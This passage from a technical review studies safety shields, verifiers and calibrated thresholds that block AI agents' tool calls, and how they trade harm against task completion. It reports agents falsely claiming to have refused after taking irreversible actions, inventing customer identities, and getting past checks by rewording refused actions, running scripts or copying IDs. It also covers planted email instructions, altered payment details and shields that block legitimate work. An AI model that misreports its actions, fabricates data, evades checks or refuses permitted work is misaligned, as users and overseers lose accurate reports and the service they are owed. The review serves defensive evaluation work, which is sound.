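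Attackers can exploit fallback controllers in a similar way. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies Simplex to drones, so that a drone switches to a simple safety controller when it detects an attack. The switch can save the drone, but the safety controller has limited performance, so the attacker may still ruin the mission. In Mehmood and colleagues' design, overloading the computer that checks new plans could have the same effect, because the system would keep following its stored plan.

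Designers can limit the damage from a refusal by confining it to the affected part of the task. If one email contains a planted instruction, the agent can set that email aside and continue with the others. Ending the whole task makes sense only if the shield can't separate the affected part from the rest.

### The harm of not acting

A specification that lists only forbidden actions treats inaction as harmless. Sha describes an infusion pump that gives a patient more painkiller when they press a button. An overdose can kill the patient, so a shield might stop the pump whenever it can't certify that another dose is safe. But stopping the pump can leave the patient in severe pain after surgery.

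Designers can add a rule that the patient must not go without pain relief for more than a set time. Leaving the pump stopped beyond that time is then unsafe, so stopping is no longer a safe response in every state. The pump needs a fallback, such as a low dose that doctors have approved in advance, together with an alarm that calls a nurse. If the low dose could still be too much for a patient, the two rules conflict, and someone with medical knowledge has to decide which risk to accept.

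## Measuring coverage against risk

To judge a shield, designers need to know how much the agent still gets done as well as how many harmful actions it takes. An infusion pump that never delivers a dose never causes an overdose, but it also leaves the patient untreated. Researchers use several measures of how much an agent gets done, and they are easy to confuse.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
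|---|---|---|
| Permissiveness | State-action pairs that the shield permits | All state-action pairs |
| Intervention rate | Proposals that the shield refuses | All proposals |
| Abstention rate | Cases in which the system does nothing because it can certify nothing | All cases |
| Coverage | Cases in which the system acts | All cases |
| Risk among admitted actions | Unsafe actions that the shield admits | All admitted actions |
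| Safe success rate | Tasks completed correctly with no violation on the way | All tasks |

A case can be a single proposal or a whole task. If the agent gets only one attempt per case, coverage is 100 per cent minus the intervention rate. If it can try again, a shield may refuse three proposals and admit the fourth. The three refusals then count towards the intervention rate but not the abstention rate.

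Permissiveness describes the shield alone, while the other measures also depend on what the agent proposes. The grid shield that Baheri and Wei built from 12,000 episodes forbids 50.5 per cent of state-action pairs, but a competent agent crossed the grid without ever proposing a forbidden move. A shield can also permit 99 per cent of pairs and still stop every correct run. A shield for the file-editing agent would do this if it forbade only one of the 96 pairs, the production write when the agent has permission and confirmation and has deleted nothing.

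Two agents can have nearly the same intervention rate and very different success rates. Baheri and Wei's file-system shield blocked 42.0 proposals per 100 executed calls for the 1.5B model and 43.4 for the 3B model. The 1.5B model never completed the task, whereas the 3B model succeeded in 38.7 per cent of episodes.

Coverage of actions can mislead in the same way. Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks of ten calls each, and the shield refuses 100 of the 1,000 calls, so coverage is 90 per cent. If it refuses the last call of every task, no task finishes, but if all the refusals fall in ten tasks, the other 90 run without interruption.

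Evaluators should count abstentions from the record of executed calls, not from the agent's own account. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents recognise when not to act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

### The reject option

The study of the trade-off between acting and abstaining comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow assigned weights to each kind of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, then looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate of such a system.

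El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, put the trade-off in terms of risk and coverage. Let g(x) be 1 if the system accepts case x and 0 if it rejects it, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if its answer would be wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

coverage = E[g(x)]

risk = E[ℓ(x) g(x)] / E[g(x)]

where E is the average over all cases. Plotting one against the other gives the risk–coverage curve.

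To draw the curve for a verifier that gives each action a risk score, one sorts labelled actions from the lowest score to the highest and admits them one at a time, recording coverage and risk after each. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this calculation. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked how much a learner can accept if it must never be wrong. Their strategy accepts a case only when every hypothesis that fits the training data gives the same label. It never errs if the true rule is among the hypotheses, and no other strategy that never errs can accept more. With a finite number of hypotheses, its coverage approaches 100 per cent as the training data grow. But when the hypotheses are linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, they construct a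 distribution of cases on which the strategy rejects everything. Similarly, a sound verifier can certify an action only if the action is safe in every situation that fits the abstract state.

### Choosing between two thresholds

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are unsafe, and the shield admits those whose risk score is at or below a threshold. The designers are considering two thresholds:

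| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Actions admitted | 900 | 600 |
| Unsafe actions admitted | 9 | 1 |
| Coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Risk among admitted actions | 1% | 0.17% |
| Safe actions refused | 89 | 381 |

Which threshold is better depends on the costs of refusals and unsafe actions. Suppose each refusal costs $1 because someone has to review the action. If an unsafe action costs $10 to put right, the looser threshold costs 100 × $1 + 9 × $10 = $190 and the stricter one costs 400 × $1 + 1 × $10 = $410. If an unsafe action costs $1,000, the stricter threshold is cheaper, at $1,400 compared with $9,100.

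The two thresholds lead to different decisions on 300 actions, 8 of which are unsafe. Refusing all 300 costs $300 and prevents 8 harmful actions, so it is worthwhile if one harmful action costs more than $37.50. By the same reasoning, refusing a single action is worthwhile if the probability of harm times the cost of harm exceeds the cost of a refusal.

Designers often can't put a number on the harm. They can instead cap the risk among admitted actions and choose the threshold with the highest coverage under that cap. In this example, they would choose the looser threshold with a cap of 1 per cent and the stricter one with a cap of 0.5 per cent. But the risk at each threshold is estimated from a sample, and one unsafe action among 600 could be due to chance.

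### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control sets a threshold that allows for such luck. Yu and colleagues' rule for whole episodes is an example, and it also works for single actions. The designers take n labelled actions held out from training the scoring model, and choose the highest threshold at which the number of harmful actions admitted, plus 1, is at most α(n + 1).

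The guarantee is that the probability of the next proposed action being both harmful and admitted is at most α. This probability is taken over the random draw of both the calibration actions and the next action.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) outlines why this works. Let an action's loss be 1 if it is harmful and admitted, and 0 otherwise. Imagine someone who already knew whether the next action was harmful and chose the largest threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 actions at or below α. The real threshold can't be higher than this one, because the added 1 counts the next action as harmful and admitted. A lower threshold never admits more harm, so the next action's loss is no greater at the real threshold than at the imagined one. The imagined threshold depends on all n + 1 actions in the same way, so the next action's expected loss there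 equals the average, which is at most α.

The last step requires the n + 1 actions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The step before it requires that loosening the threshold never reduces the loss.

The guarantee limits the harmful actions the shield admits as a share of all proposals, not as a share of admitted actions. If α is 1 per cent and the shield admits half of all proposals, up to 2 per cent of the admitted actions can be harmful. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) explains that the error rate among accepted results matters to a patient whose result a medical classifier has accepted, because it is the risk that the result is wrong.

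The simple rule can't control that second figure, because a stricter threshold can increase it. If a shield admits ten actions, one of them unsafe, the risk is 10 per cent. If a stricter threshold removes five of the safe ones, the risk rises to 20 per cent. Prinster and colleagues extend the method to losses that can rise with a stricter threshold, and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) directly targets the error rate among accepted answers.

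Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, use another rule. They fix K candidate thresholds in advance and certify a threshold if

observed risk + √( ln(K/δ) / (2m) ) ≤ ε

where m is the number of calibration actions that it admits. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold then has a true risk among admitted actions of at most ε. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had the same aim for image classifiers and similar systems: meet a risk target with a stated confidence and accept as many cases as possible.

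For the 1,000 actions above, with K = 2 and δ = 0.05, the rule adds 4.5 percentage points to the looser threshold's risk and 5.5 to the stricter one's, so it can certify only that the risks are at most about 5.5 and 5.7 per cent. The stricter threshold has the higher bound because it admits fewer actions, which provide less evidence. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives much tighter bounds of about 1.9 and 0.9 per cent.

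Both calculations assume that actions are independent. Because the actions in one run influence each other, Zhang and colleagues use only one randomly chosen action from each run. In a simulation with 40,000 such records, risk was measured as average harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The strictest limit they could certify was 0.014, four times the true risk of 0.0035 at that threshold.

### Calibrated abstention on a phone

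*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed action, based on the user's goal, the screen and the action itself. The phone executes the action if the score is within the calibrated threshold. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to abort, ask the user or tell the agent to reconsider.

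In one series of tests, Feng and colleagues set a budget of 5 per cent and varied the threshold on 1,075 held-out steps. They also removed a feature called Goal-Lock, which makes the scoring model treat the user's original goal as fixed and any text on the screen as untrusted.

| Version | Threshold | Steps executed | Steps harmful and executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Goal-Lock | 0.5 | 85.77% | 0.56% |
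| With Goal-Lock | 0.9 | 89.02% | 1.86% |
| With Goal-Lock | 0.952 (calibrated) | 89.95% | 2.42% |
| Without Goal-Lock | 0.5 | 89.21% | 4.84% |
| Without Goal-Lock | 0.9 | 93.86% | 6.51% |

The calibrated threshold stayed well within the budget here. In a separate test of the second model, the same threshold led to 5.67 per cent harmful executed steps, exceeding the budget. Coverage was also higher, at 93.30 per cent, probably because the second model released some actions that the threshold had stopped, which the conformal guarantee does not cover.

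The comparison with other methods uses a new benchmark that includes 150 tasks designed to lead to harm. On these tasks, 4.37 per cent of steps were harmful and executed, which is within the budget of 5 per cent. But the phone agent AutoGLM had a rate of 3.58 per cent with no gate, so this budget isn't demanding.

The measures also have misleading names. The "Goal Achievement Rate" of 79.80 per cent is defined as the share of steps executed, so it measures coverage rather than whether the agent achieved any goals. Feng and colleagues did measure completion on 20 ordinary tasks, of which AutoGLM completed 6 without the gate and 8 with it.

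For three of the eight methods, the reported harm rate among executed steps is lower than the harm rate among all steps. This is impossible under the definitions, because both rates count the same harmful steps and there can't be more executed steps than total steps. The comparison between methods is therefore weak evidence.

On MobileRisk, an existing benchmark, the gate flagged 76 per cent of risky cases but also 54 per cent of harmless ones. Feng and colleagues report an F1 score of 66 per cent for the gate and 19 per cent for a language model acting as critic. The F1 score combines the share of risks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so it depends on how many of the test cases are risky. The reported rates imply that half of the gate's test cases were risky, compared with about 5 per cent of the critic's. If the gate had been tested on the critic's mix of cases, its F1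 score would have been about 14 per cent.

### When the agent reacts to refusals

A conformal guarantee holds on average over cases like those in the calibration set. An agent that responds to the gate can produce cases unlike those. In the earlier example, the stricter threshold stops 19 of the 20 unsafe actions. If the agent rewords those 19 and five of the new versions score below the threshold, six unsafe actions go through instead of one.

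*Performative Risk Control* (2025) studies the general form of this problem, in which choosing a threshold changes the data it applies to. Replacing the agent has a similar effect. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one controller isn't directly valid for the next, and adds a margin for how much the two controllers can differ.

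Baheri and Wei's worst-case certificate also covers an agent that learns from refusals, as long as the certificate's assumptions about the environment hold. But it usually admits less than a calibrated threshold does, because it is designed to cover an agent far more dangerous than the real one.

Designers can include some of the agent's reactions in the calibration data by calibrating on complete runs. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for robots that can ask an expert for help. It evaluates each threshold by whether whole tasks succeed, since one uncertain action can affect everything that follows. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also calibrates on whole runs, then picks the most useful threshold that meets the risk limit. Neither approach calibrates the threshold for a new agent or a new kind of attack.

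Prinster and colleagues instead limit how much the agent changes. They start with data from an old policy known to be safe and let a new policy choose an action at most β times as often as the old one did. They use the old data to calibrate how large β can be. The method requires the exact probability that each policy gives to each action, and an environment that stays the same. They tested it on medical questions, active learning and the design of biological molecules, but not on agents that call tools.

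A shield can use both kinds of guarantee. For the file-editing agent, it can apply a proven rule to production writes and use a calibrated threshold to detect personal data in emails, which no simple rule can do.

### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

Changing the threshold only moves a system along its risk–coverage curve, and conformal calibration only picks a point on that curve. Feng and colleagues say that their calibrated threshold "dominates" the fixed ones, but in their figures it executes slightly more steps than the fixed threshold of 0.9 and allows more harm.

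Goal-Lock, by contrast, improved the curve. At about 89 per cent coverage, harmful executed steps fell from 4.84 to 1.86 per cent. To achieve this, a verifier has to rank actions better, so that more of the unsafe ones come last.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) attributes the gap between a real curve and a perfect one to five sources: inherently uncertain cases, a model too limited for the problem, poor ranking, small samples, and implementation flaws or changes in the data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) adds that rescaling the scores without changing their order can't close the gap.

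The ranking of actions can improve a lot when the score includes how bad a mistake would be. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, ranking actions by the probability of failure gave an average harm of 0.0105 across coverage levels, while ranking them by probability times consequence gave 0.0053. Rescaling the probabilities can help here because it may change the order of the products, even though it keeps the probabilities in the same order.

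Finer abstract states also help. If the state recorded chat confirmations, the file-editing agent's verifier could allow confirmed writes, which it must otherwise block along with unconfirmed ones.

More data can improve the scoring model. It also reduces the allowance for sampling error, so the shield can certify a looser threshold at the same risk limit. In Zhang and colleagues' rule, quadrupling the number of records halves that allowance.

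A better agent lowers the risk at full coverage. If the agent in the example proposed only 5 unsafe actions per 1,000 instead of 20, the shield could admit every action at a risk of 0.5 per cent, half the risk of the looser threshold at 90 per cent coverage. The gain would be smaller at stricter thresholds if the remaining unsafe actions were the hardest to detect.

The harm an agent causes also depends on how the system responds to a risky action. Zhang and colleagues compared a system that could only run an extra check with one that could also use a sandbox for reversible actions and ask a person about irreversible ones. With the same amount of computing, the share of runs with a serious harmful action was 15.53 per cent for the first system and 7.02 per cent for the second. But they assumed that human approval leaves only 4 per cent of errors in place, whereas the testers in Anthropic's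 experiment let about 86 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

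## What shields do to task completion

Two studies measured both violations and completed tasks, with and without a verifier, and reached opposite conclusions. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents almost never completed a task safely, even with a verifier that caught most violations. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents behind a shield completed at least as many tasks as without it.

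### The Verifier Tax experiment

Sah and colleagues used τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes company records through tools. A task succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each with every combination of two open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B) and three agent designs, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

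- **Tool-Calling:** the model proposes a call and the software executes it at once.
- **Triad:** the same model plays three roles. A planner picks the next step, an actor writes the call, and a verifier approves or rejects it on general grounds.
- **Triad-Safety:** as Triad, but the verifier's prompt also contains the company's rules.

After a rejection, the actor receives the verifier's reason and tries again. If the verifier rejects three proposals in one turn, the software executes the last one anyway, whereas a shield would abstain.

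An audit program then searched the logs for three kinds of violation: changing a record before checking the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit consent, and using invented data, such as a made-up customer number.

| Model and domain | Success, Tool-Calling | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, Tool-Calling | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
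| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was very low with the verifier and no higher without it, and overall success hardly changed. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that enforcement prevented safe work. These agents completed so few tasks safely without a shield that adding one could hardly have lowered the number.

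### What the verifier caught

The study's most quoted figure, that the verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of non-compliant actions, comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. For the same model and tasks, Sah and colleagues report invented data in 93.7 per cent of episodes, though their text sometimes treats this as a share of violations. If it is a share of episodes across the three designs, the rate was at least 81 per cent in each, because none can exceed 100 per cent. Most episodes with a verifier would then still have contained invented data.

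The verifier's prompt helps explain this. It requires the verifier to approve every tool that searches for a customer, because otherwise the agent could never establish who the customer is. In the paper's main example of invented data, a retail customer hesitates to share personal details, and the agent looks up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The tool accepts the invented details, and the agent completes the task. The episode had no verifier, but one that followed this prompt would have approved the lookup.

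The counting method also makes the verifier look better than it is. If the verifier rejects three proposals and the software then executes the last one, that counts as three interceptions and one leak.

The audit may also have been too strict. It forbids identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state", which could include a booking number that the customer typed into the chat. Sah and colleagues present one airline episode as a model of safe recovery. The customer gives a user ID and a booking number and demands a refund, the verifier blocks the refund because the ticket doesn't qualify, and the agent explains the rule and transfers the customer to a human. GPT-OSS-20B produced this episode in the Triad-Safety design, whose reported safe success rate is 0.0 per cent. Unless the totals leave this episode out, the audit must have labelled it unsafe. The near-zero rates may therefore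 partly reflect how the audit defines invented data. The paper describes only one check on the labels, and it used GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test.

### After a refusal

Sah and colleagues also measured recovery, the share of episodes with at least one intervention that still ended in success. In their abstract, they report that recovery ranged from 21 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks to nearly zero in retail. The low end is based on very few cases. After rejections on safety grounds, GPT-OSS-20B recovered in 8 of 25 airline cases (32 per cent) and in none of three retail cases.

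A recovery rate of about 20 per cent sounds poor until one compares it with episodes that had no refusal. Sah and colleagues sorted the 1,980 episodes that had a verifier by what went wrong:

| Problems in the episode | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 21.3% |
| Verifier rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only, such as a malformed call | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

Episodes with a rejection but no tool error succeeded almost as often as episodes without any problem. The difference was 2.6 points, and the rejections may not have caused even that, since harder tasks may lead to more rejections.

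The agents rarely got stuck on one refusal. Of 2,414 unbroken runs of rejections, more than 95 per cent were one rejection long. Only 28 episodes reached the limit of three, at which point the software executed the rejected call. Sah and colleagues re-analysed the logs as if those episodes had ended there instead, and found only one fewer success. Forced execution therefore had little effect on the success rates, although it rules out any guarantee. These counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the agent loops or stalls after nearly 85 per cent of interventions.

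### Did blocked agents find other unsafe routes?

Dantas and colleagues explain the low rate of safe success by claiming that "agents found other unsafe routes" after the verifier blocked the first. They say the monitor also blocks the invented identifiers, and the agent keeps trying new ones.

The data don't support this. Sah and colleagues describe invented identifiers as frequent in the Tool-Calling design, where no verifier blocked anything. The verifier was instructed to approve customer searches, and long series of rejections were rare. When an agent reached a third rejection, the verifier had given the same reason each time, which suggests that the agent was repeating itself rather than trying to get around the verifier. Unsafe success also didn't rise consistently when the verifier was added. It fell from 28.0 to 20.7 per cent for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks and changed by less than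 one point in the other three settings.

Dantas and colleagues also list the claim that enforcement reduces safe success among the field's principal claims. They rate its certainty as very low because it rests on one study with a narrow benchmark. A more basic problem is that safe success in that study stayed the same or rose slightly. Their own untested hypothesis is that agents seldom encounter refusals in training, so a refusal could put them in an unfamiliar situation where errors compound. If errors did compound this way, the gap between episodes with and without a rejection should be larger than the observed 2.6 points.

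### Rules enforced by program code

Hong and colleagues studied symbolic guardrails, their term for checks written as ordinary program code. They first looked for benchmarks with rules precise enough to enforce. Of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, 61 per cent had no stated requirements, and another 24 per cent had only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". They chose two of the few with precise rules and added a third benchmark, MedAgentBench, for which they had language models write a policy.

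| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements that code can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 42 of 51 |
| CAR-bench | In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 34 of 57 |

Code can enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74 per cent). Nearly all of the 93 need only a simple check, such as comparing a call's arguments with the database. Five need temporal logic or a record of where data came from.

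The other requirements concern tone, unsupported statements, loosely defined procedures or judgement. For example, a τ²-bench agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could enforce a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer replies with only the word "compensation", but many customers with a valid claim would never type that.

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the checks. The violation column counts runs that broke at least one rule the code can enforce.

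| Benchmark and model | Violations without checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The checks reduced violations of these rules to zero by construction, so every success was also safe under them. The gains were statistically significant on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench but not on τ²-bench, where the difference for GPT-5 was one task out of 50. A sample of that size could easily miss a loss of a few points. On MedAgentBench, agents with a simpler set of two generic tools and no checks succeeded in 64 per cent of tasks, which is not significantly different from 67 per cent.

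After reading the logs, Hong and colleagues suggest that refusals helped because each came with an explanation. Much like Baheri and Wei's 3B model, the agent learned which rule it had broken and could try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result.

There are at least two other possible reasons. Some τ²-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. If the correct outcome is an unchanged database, a shield that blocks the refund also helps the agent pass the task. The checks also added arguments to six of the 16 τ²-bench tools, which may have led the agent to look up facts it would otherwise have skipped. The extra arguments can't be the whole explanation, because CAR-bench had the largest gain without them.

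One of those arguments shows a limit of the guarantee. In the example, the tool for cancelling a ticket also takes a user ID and compares it with the ticket's owner. If the agent supplies that ID, it can pass the check by copying the owner's ID from the ticket. The check then shows only that the two IDs match, not that the customer in the chat owns the ticket. Without a separate record of who has logged in, such a check doesn't prevent the kind of false identity in the "John Doe" example.

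### Further measurements

Other experiments with deterministic checks mostly found small effects on τ²-bench. *LEANGUARD* tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without a shield, they completed 72.7 per cent of tasks. With a shield, they completed 68.9 per cent when told only that a call had not run, and 70.9 per cent when also told which rule it broke and given a hint. Four of the five models did better with these explanations, but the largest completed 71.2 per cent of tasks with them and 75.9 per cent when refusals had no explanation. Each task ran only once per condition, so differences of this size for a single model may be due to chance.

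The shield in *LEANGUARD* had few harmful changes to prevent. The unshielded runs included at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 episodes. The shield stopped 1,702 calls across the two shielded conditions. About a third of these were invalid, mostly because the agent tried to use tools it didn't have, which were on the customer's own phone.

*NOMOS*, whose developers work for the company Corners, tested an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. The share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent on airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent on retail tasks. Task success stayed the same or improved. The airline agent also became more consistent, completing significantly more tasks in every one of two, three or four attempts. It made 116 state-changing calls instead of 353, so most of its earlier changes were not needed for success.

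Dantas and colleagues cite results for stronger models from Agent-C, which resamples refused calls. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent and task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

Agents also fail for reasons that no shield addresses. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software and includes 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions. Over sixteen runs, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2 per cent of the 2,640 trials. Most failures on these tasks occurred because the agent left required work undone.

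### When the task needs the forbidden action

Task completion falls much more when legitimate work requires a call that the shield can't certify. In a second experiment in *LEANGUARD*, on a benchmark of attacks called DTap, the shield let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The largest model's completion rate fell by a similar proportion, from 74.9 to 18.1 per cent. The shield didn't reduce completion of the telecom tasks, where harmless requests required no changes.

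A narrower rule can have the same effect on particular tasks. The developers of *NOMOS* compared it with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same 26-billion-parameter model:

| Shield | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, with generated policies | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The account number appears only in that file, where an attacker could have altered it, and neither *NOMOS* nor Progent can tell the real number from an altered one. *NOMOS* allows payments only to accounts that the user named or has paid before, so it blocks the payment whether or not the number was altered. Progent bases its policy on the request, which doesn't name an account, so the policy can allow a payment to the attacker.

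The difference between the shields is not significant because the test included only 16 harmless tasks. One shield's developers also ran the test themselves. Progent's own developers measured a much smaller loss, from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent, on all of AgentDojo. The smaller sample, the banking tasks and the weaker model that wrote the policies could all have contributed to the larger loss here.

Faulty rules make agents fail tasks for reasons unrelated to safety. When *NOMOS* translated the clause "authenticate the user before any action", the first draft blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past that point. Sah and colleagues avoided the same deadlock by setting their verifier to approve all customer searches, but this let invented identities through. A better rule would allow a search only with details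 the customer has given.

### The cost in computing

The "tax" in the title of Sah and colleagues' paper refers partly to extra computation. With a verifier, their agents made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from 32,500 to 90,100 tokens per episode. Tokens rose faster than calls because each new call also included the messages from earlier planning and checking. In the setting with the highest token use, one episode in twenty used at least 355,000 tokens.

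Triad had about the same overhead as Triad-Safety, so including the company's rules added very little. The extra overhead came from calling the model for three roles in every turn. Every design with a verifier also had a planner, so the figures overstate the overhead of verification alone.

*NOMOS* measured a language-model verifier without a planner by rebuilding PolicyGuard, in which a model reads the whole conversation before each state-changing call. Over 250 simulated airline conversations, the rebuilt verifier needed 347 extra model calls and increased the average running time by 74 per cent. The NOMOS gate decides in microseconds without calling a model. With checks that fast, almost all the remaining overhead comes from the agent's extra attempts after a refusal. Few developers measure overhead, and Dantas and colleagues found that of six enforcement systems, only AgentSpec reported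 it in units of time.

### Checks in deployed products

Some coding agents already use deterministic checks. *ActPlane* (2026) names hooks in Anthropic's Claude Code, which can run an operator's own check on a tool call, and the approval policies in OpenAI's Codex. *ActPlane* groups both with AgentSpec as systems that match patterns in the tool call.

A pattern can only match what appears in the call. If a rule forbids deleting a file, the agent can still run a script that deletes it, because the call may contain only the script's name. *ActPlane* enforces rules in the operating system, where the deletion itself is visible. On 190 recorded runs from a benchmark designed to include evasions, it detected 77.2 per cent of violations, while pattern matching and two other methods that work on tool calls detected between 34 and 40 per cent. The test deliberately favours checks below the level of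 tool calls, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary use.

Dantas and colleagues report that Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production. The system combines learned detectors with a fixed analysis of generated code, so only part of it is deterministic. On AgentDojo, it cut attack success by 90 per cent, to 1.75 per cent. Neither this figure nor the detection rates above measure how much work the checks block in daily use.

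### Why the results differ

The two main studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Sah and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The agent's own model, with a different prompt | Program code |
| Success without a shield | 5 to 29% | 36 to 68% |
| Violations counted | Everything the audit flagged | Only rules that the code enforces |
| After a refusal | A reason and another try, but execution after three rejections | An error message, and the call never runs |

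The two studies' safe success rates probably differ mostly because the studies count violations differently. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, a task completed behind the shield can't be unsafe, because the same code defines and blocks violations. Sah and colleagues counted violations that their verifier was set to allow. To separate the effect of the verifier from that of the counting method, researchers would have to run one agent on the same tasks with each kind of verifier and audit every run the same way.

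The models matter too, since an agent that rarely completes a task can't recover often either. But a larger model doesn't necessarily complete more tasks. The Qwen model with 2 billion parameters completed 68.3 per cent of its τ²-bench tasks without a shield, about three times the rate of GPT-OSS-20B on τ-bench, although the two experiments also used different tasks, prompts and simulated customers. More turns would not have helped GPT-OSS-20B much. In a separate series of retail runs, doubling its limit from 15 to 30 turns raised its success rate only from 3.2 to 5.2 per cent, and longer limits added nothing.

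Feedback explains little of the contrast, because both studies told the agent why its call had failed. When researchers varied only the feedback in *LEANGUARD*, it added about two percentage points on average. A shield can also modify a call instead of blocking it entirely. In the test plan for *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), the correct response is to allow a modified version of the call in 54 of 71 cases and to deny the call in only ten.

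The actions a shield permits seem to affect task completion more than how it refuses the others. On τ²-bench, an agent that forgot to ask for confirmation can ask the customer and repeat the call. An agent with read-only access cannot make a required change, however much feedback it gets. Before deployment, operators can look for rules that would prevent task completion by replaying them over recorded runs that completed their tasks. *NOMOS* reports that this check found a draft rule that would have refused 95.9 per cent of the calls it governed in successful runs.
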